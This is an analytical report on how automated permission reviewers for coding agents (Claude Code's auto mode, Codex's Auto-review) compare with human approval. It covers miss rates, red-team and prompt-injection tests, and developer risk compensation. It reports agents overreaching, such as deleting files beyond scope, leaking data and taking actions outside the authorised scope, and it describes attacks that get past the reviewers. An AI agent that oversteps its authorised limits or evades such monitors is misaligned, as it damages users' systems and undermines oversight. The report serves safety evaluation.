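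A developer who wants to follow Anthropic's advice can write ask rules, for example to bring back the prompt before every push. Since 30 October, Claude Code has also let users approve a blocked action from its list only when they can read the whole action on screen. But auto mode requires developers to decide in advance which operations to review, whereas under manual approval a prompt appeared before a sensitive command whether or not they had thought about it. The people who received auto mode by default are the least likely to have made that decision.

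## 2026: automated reviewers compared with human approval

A developer who switches from permission prompts to an automated reviewer replaces one imperfect check with another. If the developer then gives the agent more freedom, the point at which the benefit of switching disappears depends on how many dangerous actions each check misses. Anthropic published miss rates for its reviewer in March 2026 and a direct comparison with people in August.

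### The March tests

Anthropic's engineers tested auto mode's classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for its staff, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. They reported results for the quick filter alone and for the full classifier, which adds the slower stage with written reasoning.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
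|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full classifier | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Anthropic called the 17% "the honest number" because in those cases an agent had really tried to do something dangerous while working on a user's problem.

The rarity of dangerous actions partly determines whether the slower stage is worth its extra misses. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 100,000 actions the quick filter alone would block about 93 of the 100 dangerous ones and nearly 8,500 harmless ones, so only one block in 92 would be justified. The full classifier would block 83 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones, or one justified block in six. Developers who saw 91 false alarms for every real one would probably learn to override them, as many Chrome users did with certificate warnings. But the extra misses also lower the break-even exposure, which falls from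 about 15 with the filter alone to about 6 with both stages for someone who used to work in bypass mode.

Fifty-two cases are too few to measure the miss rate precisely. If the classifier missed nine of them, the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%, so the same developer's break-even exposure could be between about 3 and 11.

The cases may also be unrepresentative. Anthropic took them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or the company had flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed. The engineers used the same cases to tune the quick filter, so it would probably do worse than 6.6% on new ones.

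Even a low rate of false blocks adds up over a session. At 0.4% per action, a session of 26 actions has about a 10% chance of including at least one. In August, Anthropic reported that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto since mid-May had included a block, and took this as evidence that the reviewer was useful. False alarms alone could explain that figure if the sessions were of ordinary length.

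### 1,053 testers, one dangerous command each

For the August comparison, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

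| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Chance cannot explain a gap that large.

Requiring human approval for every command, in addition to auto mode's, would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, perhaps because a command that a classifier allows also looks harmless to a person.

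The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, although testers who clicked through prompts quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50. Fatigue cannot explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

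### How far the experiment applies to developers

The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. As a rough comparison, people overrode Firefox's certificate warnings about 1.7 to 2.4 times as often in laboratory experiments as in everyday browsing. If the testers' 86% miss rate for clearly dangerous commands was inflated by the same factor, developers at work would miss about 36% to 52%, still much more than the reviewer.

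Other features of the experiment should have helped the testers. They knew that someone was watching, and each of them saw a dangerous command within one session. A developer may see none for weeks, and the prevalence effect suggests that people are more likely to miss a dangerous command when they see one so rarely.

A survey of working developers also suggests that people who review code carefully can be careless when approving actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. That type could be fairly safe, such as reading a file, so the figure is not a miss rate. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions this way more often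 than others. They may have used agents more, but knowing about these problems had evidently not made them read every prompt.

Anthropic sells the reviewer and published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing a wide gap between the reviewer and the human testers. It did not report how many different commands the testers saw. If there were only a few, the reviewer's 89% could depend heavily on one or two of them. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about the security of AI agents, found the result believable but pointed out that auto mode would have let the other 11% run (Willison, 2026).

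The experiment also included no harmless commands on which to compare the reviewer with the testers, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests for this weakness by pairing each dangerous task with a safe version, in which the user's request and the agent's command are the same but the tool is harmless. Reviewers that judged only the text blocked dangerous commands and their safe versions alike. Predicting a command's effects reduced harm but not false blocks, while observing the effects reduced both. A catch rate therefore means little without a false-block rate from similar work, and Anthropic published no new false-block rate in August.

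### OpenAI's tests and deliberate attacks

OpenAI tested its reviewer for Codex mostly on synthetic cases. Trębacz and colleagues report that it caught 90.3% of synthetic overreach and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. The 99.3% figure covers attacks that run an attacker's code or send data out. The rate fell to 90.2% when they included attacks that delete or tamper with data, though they often agreed with the reviewer that the cases it allowed were not serious. On a harder set of monitoring tests, the reviewer caught 96.1%, but rejecting any one action in a series counted as a success.

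The reviewer also approved 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI's staff had approved in real work. This suggests that it would rarely interrupt work people would allow, but it is weaker evidence of safety, since people approve some requests they should refuse. OpenAI did not give the same dangerous cases to people, so its results cannot show how much better the reviewer is than a person.

Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test its reviewer before making it the default. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the ones that worked. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about the project, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those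 the old version had caught. Anthropic warns that these attacks are more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted, and that the 7% does not apply to ordinary use.

Trajectory Labs, another outside company, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with Codex's reviewer. The Claude result is mostly due to the models themselves, because attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time even in bypass mode. The test could therefore hardly measure what the reviewer added. Without the reviewer, 19.03% of attempts succeeded against the OpenAI model, so the reviewer appears to have stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would have worked. Later in August, Willison (2026) relayed security researcher Johann Rehberger's report of an attack on auto mode that worked about 80% of the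 time.

### When the user's request is vague

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates by testing requests that leave the limits of the task unclear. In April, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 such requests, for jobs like cancelling computing tasks and deleting old files. Of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change, 81% got through.

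Part of the problem was that 37% of all actions that changed something were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review. But the classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it examined. It missed 70.3% of those that went too far. It blocked the other 29.7%, but it also blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones, so it could not tell the two apart on this set. Ji and colleagues chose unusually ambiguous tasks, so they do not think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%.

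In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same 128 tasks in November with newer versions of three products. Each reviewer judged the actions its own agent proposed.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
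| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The samples are small, and the reviewers were inconsistent. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 Claude Code actions in two later comparisons, the reviewer missed 10 in the first and 16 in the second.

The reviewers often had no way to know the right answer. For instance, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, but doesn't mention that under the benchmark's rules only that user's own files may be deleted. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits, the three reviewers missed between 8% and 26% of those 132 actions and blocked fewer authorised ones. A stronger reviewer model did not help in the same way. Claude Code missed fewer out-of-scope actions with one,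 but only because the model refused to answer whenever the slower stage consulted it, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

A developer reading an approval prompt has an advantage here because they know whose files they meant. Neither group of researchers tested people on these tasks, so nobody knows how often developers would use that knowledge. A tired developer might approve the deletion anyway, but one who read the prompt could catch a mistake that no reviewer could recognise from the request alone.

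Stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. With the original requests, 91 of 384 runs ended with changes outside the permitted scope. With the added sentence, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in another 384 runs. The researchers wrote that sentence from the benchmark's answer key, whereas real users will often leave something out. Still, a clearer request can both reduce out-of-scope attempts and improve the catch rate.

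### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's comparison of sessions in May and June comes closest to evidence from real use. It used sessions that the company's safety systems had already flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A reversible change to local files scored 0 for severity, and deleting rows from a live database scored 7.

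Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested, but the company did not publish the number of sessions, so outsiders cannot calculate a margin of error.

Auto mode was optional for most users at that time, and those who chose it may have differed from the rest. Developers working on live databases may have kept manual approval as a precaution, and they would have had more chances to cause severe harm whichever check they used. Or people who chose auto mode may have been giving their agents riskier work, which would make the automated reviewer look worse than it was.

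Because the comparison covers only flagged sessions, the percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the system flags. As an invented example, suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm. If the system flags 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the rate is 6.3%. If it flags 2,625 auto mode sessions, again including all 63, the rate is 2.4%. It might flag more auto mode sessions because they are longer and contain more that could trigger a flag. Auto mode would then look more than twice as safe, even though both modes had the same number of harmful sessions. The bias could also make auto mode look less safe than it is. Anthropic could settle this by grading a random sample of all sessions, but serious harm is probably so rare that the sample would have to be very large.

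### The break-even exposure with real figures

With the miss rates from the August experiment, the break-even exposure is 0.864 / 0.11, or about 7.9. If developers behaved like the testers, agents could attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions before total harm returned to its old level. Other tests of the reviewer give different results.

| Test of Claude Code's reviewer | Miss rate | Break-even for someone leaving bypass mode | Break-even for someone who missed 86.4% |
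|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data leaks, March | 5.7% | 17.5 | 15.2 |
| Clearly dangerous commands, August | 11% | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| Real overreach, March | 17% | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Vague requests, November | 54% | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The last column applies the testers' miss rate to every kind of danger, but the testers saw only clearly dangerous commands. When a request is vague, a developer who considers what they meant by it might miss less than 54%. The break-even would then be below 1, so switching to the reviewer would increase harm even if exposure stayed the same.

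Exposure could rise eightfold. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on harmless requests with the permission checks switched off. The same Claude model overreached in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which is designed to stop and ask before continuing, and in 27.7% of runs in another product. The researchers built the tasks to tempt agents into overreach, so the rates do not describe everyday work. But the 25-fold difference shows that the way a product runs a model can change exposure by more than the reviewer's whole advantage in the August experiment.

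The flagged sessions suggest a smaller benefit than the experiment does. Serious harm was 6.3 / 2.4, or about 2.6, times as common under manual approval. This ratio compares harm, so it already includes any change in exposure, whereas the 7.9 assumes that exposure stays the same. If both figures were accurate and described the same kind of user, exposure times average loss must have grown by a factor of

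7.9 / 2.6 ≈ 3

Suppose an agent under manual approval attempts 100 dangerous actions, and 86 get through. With auto mode, 11 would get through if the number of attempts stayed the same. To match the ratio from the flagged sessions, about 33 would have to get through, which would take 300 attempts. Auto mode would then reduce the harm by 62%, rather than the 87% expected from the experiment alone, and Evans's feedback factor would be about −0.3.

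Risk compensation would produce this pattern, but the pattern could also appear without anyone feeling safer. Auto mode lets an agent work longer without stopping, so a session may contain three times as many dangerous attempts just because it contains three times as many actions. The developer may also be getting three times as much work done.

Exposure may not have changed at all. Real developers might miss 45% of dangerous commands, which is within the range suggested by the browser comparison. The reviewer missed 17% of real overreach. At those rates, the expected ratio is 0.45 / 0.17, or about 2.6, which would match the flagged sessions without any risk compensation. Differences in who chose auto mode and which sessions the company flagged could also explain the gap.

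Anthropic could test these explanations by running its classifier silently in sessions with manual approval and counting the actions it would have blocked. It could also compare the same users before and after auto mode became their default, so that differences between users who chose the mode and those who didn't would skew the results less. If dangerous attempts rose per session but not per action, longer sessions would be the likely cause. If they also rose per action, Anthropic could then check whether those users had given their agents riskier tasks or wider access.

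## 2026: whether people give guarded agents wider permissions

Developers who feel protected by automated reviewers may give their agents riskier work or wider access. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of this. The available evidence comes from surveys, a few small experiments, and vendors' accounts of their own staff and customers.

### What developers say they would allow

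In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. 81.3% said the same about access with clear limits, and 55.1% about safeguards that constrain risky actions.

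These answers are consistent with both reasonable delegation and risk compensation, because an isolated environment does limit the damage. The survey did not ask how much protection people thought they had or how much more they would allow. The lower figure for safeguards might mean that people rely more on a fixed boundary than on a tool that judges each action. But the question did not mention automated reviewers, and respondents chose from a preset list of reasons.

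Three of the interviewees said they paid less attention to permission requests inside a controlled environment. One survey respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools so that the agents wouldn't need constant supervision. This is a sensible use of a sandbox if its limits are tight enough. But one of the three interviewees had given an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent changed other projects too.

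Many respondents said some of their limits were fixed. Sensitive data was off limits for 61.7%, and full administrator access for 56.1%. Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, and recorded their answers rather than their behavior. Some respondents might relax these limits under a deadline, or after a vendor announced a better safeguard.

### Developers with more safeguards

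Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about how much autonomy they currently gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning, and which safeguards they used. If safeguards generally made people bolder, developers who used more of them should have given their agents more autonomy. The researchers tested 110 pairs of activities and safeguards and found no significant link between autonomy and safeguard use in any of them.

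This is evidence against a general tendency, but a narrower one could have gone undetected. The researchers corrected for the large number of comparisons, so by a rough calculation, a single link would have needed a correlation of about 0.25 to be significant. A weaker link across most of the pairs would probably have been detected, because the correction is less strict when many results point to an effect.

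The survey could also miss risk compensation if cautious developers start out giving their agents less freedom and also use more safeguards. If the safeguards then made these developers somewhat bolder, they might give their agents about as much freedom as everyone else, and the survey would show no link between safeguards and freedom. The most common safeguards were also poor proxies for an automated reviewer because they interrupt people, which an automated reviewer is meant to avoid. They included approval or warnings before risky actions, which 63% of developers used, and extra human review of high-risk changes, which 50% used.

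Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not compensate by reading permission prompts more carefully. In 48 of 77 comparisons, more autonomy was associated with more frequent approval without close review. Some people may be more relaxed about agents, which would produce this pattern even if no safeguard changed their behaviour. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, compared with 2.1% for differences between activities.

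Wu and colleagues also asked what would persuade developers to grant more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned reliability, 35% being able to see what the agent was doing, 34% limits on it, and 19% being able to contain or undo its mistakes. One developer would be more comfortable giving an agent "broad freedom" if it could not easily cause "a large, silent failure". Many developers say they would give agents more freedom if they had better protection, but those who already had more safeguards had not given them noticeably more. Their safeguards may not have provided the protection they wanted, or people may predict their own behaviour badly.

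### Yan's simulated day

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of controlling an agent. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and other errands. The agent proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. Eleven were needed for the day's tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

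One group approved or refused every action. Another had an automated reviewer that could allow an action or send it to the participant. The third group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Who made the decisions | People | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when prompted | All overreach that went ahead |
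|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 34 | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 96 of 238 (40.3%) |
| An automated reviewer and the participant | 44 | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) |
| The participant's own rules and the participant | 35 | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (66.8%) | 148 of 245 (60.4%) |

The automated reviewer allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the participants, including all seven cases of overreach. People with the reviewer therefore judged the same seven cases as people who had to review every action themselves, and they approved slightly more of them. This is consistent with complacency, but chance could easily explain it. A rough calculation from the margins of error that Yan reports for other comparisons puts the true approval rate with the reviewer anywhere from 6 percentage points lower to 17 points higher than without it. A study would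 need about 300 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of the size observed.

The reviewer also changed the mix of prompts. Overreach made up 7 of the 10 prompts that people with the reviewer saw, compared with 7 of 18 for those who approved everything. The prevalence effect predicts that people will catch more overreach when it is more common. If the reviewer also made them trust the agent more, the two effects could have partly cancelled out.

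The 66.8% figure is not directly comparable with the others, because people who wrote rules saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask". Their "never" rules had already blocked 31 cases of overreach, probably including many they would have refused if asked. Removing likely refusals raises the approval rate among the remaining prompts, even if nobody becomes less careful. Their "allow" rules also let 15 cases through without a prompt. Counting every case gives the fairer figure of 60.4%.

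That is still about 20 points higher than for people who approved each action themselves, so the selection of prompts explains only part of the gap. The gap is statistically reliable, but the difference between the group with their own rules and the group with the automated reviewer was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added more people to the rules group after the initial random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

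Extra privacy controls led students in Brandimarte and colleagues' study to release more information, but the ratings here offer little evidence that writing rules similarly made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, and those who wrote rules did not feel reliably more in control than the others. The rule writers also rarely gave the agent standing permission. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask" and only ten were "allow".

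Approving overreach was not always careless. Yan counted any action outside the assigned tasks as overreach. This included calling the airport to confirm the flight, which more than 80% of people in every group approved. Nobody had real money or messages at stake. People with the automated reviewer also could not give the agent wider access, so the experiment tested how they answered prompts, not whether a reviewer leads people to loosen permissions.

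### Narrower permissions, granted more often

A smaller experiment, reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026), did record the permissions people granted. It tested ConLeash, a tool that lets users attach limits to a standing permission. With ordinary prompts, choosing "Always Allow" for a file search permits every later search in any location. With ConLeash, users can allow searches in one folder, and the tool prompts them again if the agent tries to search elsewhere.

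Sixteen people used ConLeash for some tasks and ordinary prompts for others. They chose "Always Allow" in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, which limits that permission, and in 13.3% of decisions with ordinary prompts.

Whether the agents ended up with more access depends on how much each permission covered. If the average limited permission gave an agent less than 29% of the access that an ordinary one did, total access fell. Li and colleagues did not report how much access the limited permissions gave. Since ConLeash enforced the limits and prompted users again when an agent reached them, the result looks more like reasonable delegation than risk compensation.

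The same 16 people were wary of automated reviewers. Fourteen said they would use Claude Code's auto mode only for low-stakes tasks, and one would not use it at all. If they behaved as they said, a reviewer would not lead them to hand over their riskiest work. But they were asked about auto mode after using a competing tool the researchers had built, and they did not try auto mode during the study.

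*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) also found that people's willingness to let an agent act without asking depends on the task. Twenty computer science students used the agent OpenClaw for five everyday jobs. They were willing to let it find files and plan a schedule, but strongly wanted it to ask before emailing a professor. The email mattered less than checking a graded assignment for submission, but sending it was irreversible. The study did not vary the safeguards, so it could not show whether better protection would have changed the students' minds.

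People may be less cautious when the agent's job is to protect them. In *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026), a study of possible AI agents for managing personal privacy, several participants implied they would give such an agent broad access so it could manage "everything". Others worried that one mistake could then spread across all their linked accounts. The participants were describing an imagined product, so their answers are weak evidence of what people would do.

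### More work after the switch

Vendors' figures suggest that people do more with agents once an automated reviewer is available. Anthropic reports that among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who used auto mode submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). The company did not say whether it compared them with other users or with their own earlier work. If it compared them with other users, the difference may exist because the most active developers were more likely to adopt auto mode.

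For most people, a 25% rise in output would fall far short of cancelling the reviewer's benefit. If dangerous attempts grew in proportion, exposure would be 1.25 times as high, but in Anthropic's August experiment it would have had to be about 7.9 times as high to cancel the benefit. Exposure could have grown faster than output, however, because an agent may run for hours without producing a pull request, and a developer may use it for jobs that never produce one, such as managing servers.

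*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as it did under the previous default. Much of this increase occurs because the reviewer removes most of the prompts that used to interrupt the agent, so the figure does not show that people give it longer tasks. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval, but this figure has the same limitation.

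Individual accounts show more clearly how work changed. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, usually runs three or four sessions in auto mode at once and checks on them when needed. He once started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. He told Vorwerck that only auto mode makes this kind of work possible. Nuro had considered it too dangerous to let engineers skip permission checks altogether.

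Suppose an engineer used to run one agent for eight hours a day, and now runs four for eight hours and another for seven hours overnight. The agents' total working time would rise nearly fivefold, from 8 hours a day to 39. If dangerous attempts rose in proportion, the increase would stay below the 7.9 from the August experiment. But at the reviewer's 17% miss rate for real overreach, where the break-even exposure was 5.1, it would cancel almost all of the benefit. This is an extreme case, and the engineer may also get several times as much work done.

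At OpenAI, sessions with Auto-review accounted for most of the use of the Codex desktop app by the end of April, and their share was growing, according to Trębacz and colleagues. They measured use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Long unattended tasks use many tokens, so a minority of staff could account for most of the total. The figure also does not show whether the staff using Auto-review had previously approved actions by hand or given Codex full access.

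These accounts show people using agents in ways they would have avoided without a reviewer. This would be risk compensation rather than delegation if those people had misjudged how well they were protected, but the accounts give no evidence that they had. Vorwerck's article is also on Anthropic's own site and covers three satisfied customers. A company that regretted giving its agents too much access would be unlikely to appear there.

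### From bypass mode and from careful review

A background reviewer reduces the risk for a developer who worked in bypass mode but can raise it for one who read every prompt carefully, even if neither uses the agent differently.

Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he wanted the speed of bypass mode with less danger. For his most sensitive work, such as changes to live infrastructure, he switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand. A developer who moves routine work from bypass mode to auto mode and still reviews the riskiest work by hand should be safer overall.

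Zhou's case is less clear. Before auto mode, he had built a tool that used a small model to approve about 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. He abandoned it when auto mode was released, so a person no longer checks most of those sensitive actions. Auto mode's classifier may judge them better than a busy colleague would, but neither Zhou nor Anthropic has published a comparison. Zhou still reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they are posted, and Nuro's engineers block the most dangerous commands.

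At Garner Health, the teams that work on the company's core intellectual property had been the most sceptical about skipping permission checks. They also adopted auto mode, and made its instructions stricter or more permissive depending on the work. If they had been reviewing commands carefully before, the change could have increased their risk.

Average results can hide this difference. In an invented example, 100 developers each have an agent that attempts 100 dangerous actions a year. Twenty-five developers use bypass mode and catch none of these actions, while the other 75 read prompts carefully and catch 90%. All 100 then switch to a reviewer that catches 83%, the rate Anthropic's reviewer achieved on real overreach in March.

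| Dangerous actions that get through in a year | Before the switch | After, with the same exposure | After, if careful reviewers' exposure doubles | After, if it triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 developers from bypass mode | 2,500 | 425 | 425 | 425 |
| 75 careful reviewers | 750 | 1,275 | 2,550 | 3,825 |
| All 100 developers | 3,250 | 1,700 | 2,975 | 4,250 |

If exposure stays the same, the total falls by almost half, but three quarters of the developers are worse off. The total stays below its old level until the careful reviewers' exposure reaches about 2.2 times its original level. An organisation that looked only at the total could conclude that the switch had helped everyone.

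Careful reviewers are probably much rarer than in this example. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, but only three of the 16 people in the ConLeash study said the same. Anthropic's testers caught 17% of clearly dangerous commands even early in a session. Most people who consider themselves careful may therefore gain from a reviewer too, though nobody has measured how much the most careful developers catch.

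The mix of people switching has probably also changed. Anthropic first promoted auto mode as a safer alternative to bypass mode, and made it available to all Claude Code users on 10 July. People who still used manual approval in August had not switched despite having at least a month to do so. Some had probably never looked at the setting, but others may have preferred to check actions themselves. Figures from early adopters may not apply to either group.

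### Telling people about a safeguard, or hiding it

No published experiment appears to have told only some developers about a safeguard and recorded the permissions each group granted. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is one of the closest. Thirty-six people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes faulty code that passed the automated checks, and sometimes code that visibly failed them. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the faults that passed the checks, while feeling highly confident.

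This suggests that people treat a passed check as evidence that the work is sound, as a developer might when an automated reviewer blocks nothing. But Dissanayake and colleagues varied only the faults in the code. They did not vary what people knew about the checks or measure whether anyone gave the agent more access.

To separate the effect of having a safeguard from the effect of believing in one, researchers would have to vary the two independently. They could randomly assign developers to four groups, two with a working reviewer and two without. Within each pair, the researchers would tell one group that a reviewer was checking the agent's actions and tell the other nothing.

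Every developer would use the agent for several weeks on a disposable copy of a realistic project. They would start with narrow permissions that they could widen at any time. The researchers would record which folders, passwords and outside services each developer gave the agent, how many agents they ran at once, which tasks they assigned and how often they checked the results. Invented results for the average number of services that developers connected might look like this:

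| | Told that a reviewer is checking | Told nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer working | 8 | 5 |
| No reviewer | 7 | 4 |

In this example, developers who are told there is a reviewer connect three more services because they believe it, whether or not the reviewer exists. A working reviewer leads them to connect one more, perhaps because they see fewer accidents. Developers who wrongly believe there is a reviewer connect seven services instead of four, so if exposure grows in proportion to the number of services, the harm rises by 75%.

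All four groups would need to see the same permission prompts. Otherwise, developers with a reviewer might grant more access because the agent was more convenient, not because they felt safer. The researchers could add a group with a reviewer and no prompts to measure the effect of convenience. When the reviewer blocked an action for developers who did not know they had a reviewer, the agent could report an ordinary error.

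The experiment could also help distinguish delegation from risk compensation. The researchers could tell some developers how often the reviewer misses dangerous actions and tell others only that it is working. If the second group granted much more access than the first, they probably overestimated the reviewer.

People don't always take in what they are told. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how well people notice attacks on AI agents, only 24% of users noticed an initial security disclaimer. Researchers would therefore have to ask developers afterwards what they thought was protecting them. People can also have an automated reviewer without understanding it. A customer posting on OpenAI's forum (*What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*) found that the reviewer accounted for a large share of their organisation's 12,092 Codex turns in a month, and asked what it did.

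Suppose that 40% of developers would connect the agent to a copy of a live database without being told about a reviewer, and 50% would if told. The experiment would then need about 385 developers in each condition, or 770 in all, to detect the difference reliably. Developers may also take more risks with a disposable project than with their employer's systems, but this would affect the overall level of risk more than the difference between the groups.

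### The August default as a natural experiment

Anthropic's staggered change of defaults offers another way to study the question. Team customers got the new default on 14 August, some weeks before Enterprise customers, so researchers could compare how permissions changed in the two groups during that gap. Suppose they measured the share of developers whose agent could reach a live database and found these invented figures:

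| | Early August | Early September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team customers, whose default changed | 30% | 36% | 6 points |
| Enterprise customers, whose default had not changed yet | 25% | 29% | 4 points |

The estimated effect of the new default is two points, which is the six-point rise in access among customers who got it minus the four-point rise among Enterprise customers. This method assumes that access would have changed at the same rate in both groups without the new default. Researchers could check whether it had been doing so in the months before August. This matters because developers were already adding allow-rules every week.

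The new default did not affect people who had chosen their own setting, but researchers should still include them in both groups, because leaving them out would remove some of the most deliberate users. If the new default moved 40% of Team customers into auto mode, a two-point rise across all Team customers would mean a rise of about five points among those who moved. Cohen and Einav used a similar approach to study seat belt laws, since many drivers already wore belts or ignored the law.

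Useful measures of wider permissions would include the systems an agent can reach, the passwords it can use and the number of agents running at once. The number of new allow-rules would be less reliable. Developers in auto mode see few prompts, so they have less reason to write these rules, and Claude Code suspends the broadest ones anyway. A fall in new rules would therefore not prove that people had become more careful.

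Publicity is harder to account for, because Enterprise developers could also read Anthropic's 7 August announcement of the change. If the announcement made everyone bolder, comparing the groups would miss that effect. Researchers could look for it in the week before the default changed, but on 7 August Anthropic also stopped charging for the reviewer's extra computing on some plans, which could have attracted new users by itself.

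Researchers could also compare people whose models support auto mode with people whose models don't. Anthropic's *Availability by model provider* notes that on some services, the feature works only with certain newer models. This comparison would be less reliable, though, because a newer model may attempt fewer dangerous actions, or people may give it harder work.

Even a well-run comparison would measure the combined effect of fewer prompts, a working reviewer and a notice about the reviewer. It could show whether the new default led people to widen permissions, but not whether they did so because they felt safer. Separate results for people who had used bypass mode and people who had used manual approval would still be valuable, since an average across both groups could hide harm to those who had reviewed actions carefully.

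Anthropic has the records to make this comparison across its customers. An employer that logs its agents' activity, as Garner Health does, could run a better-controlled version by randomly choosing which teams get a new default first.
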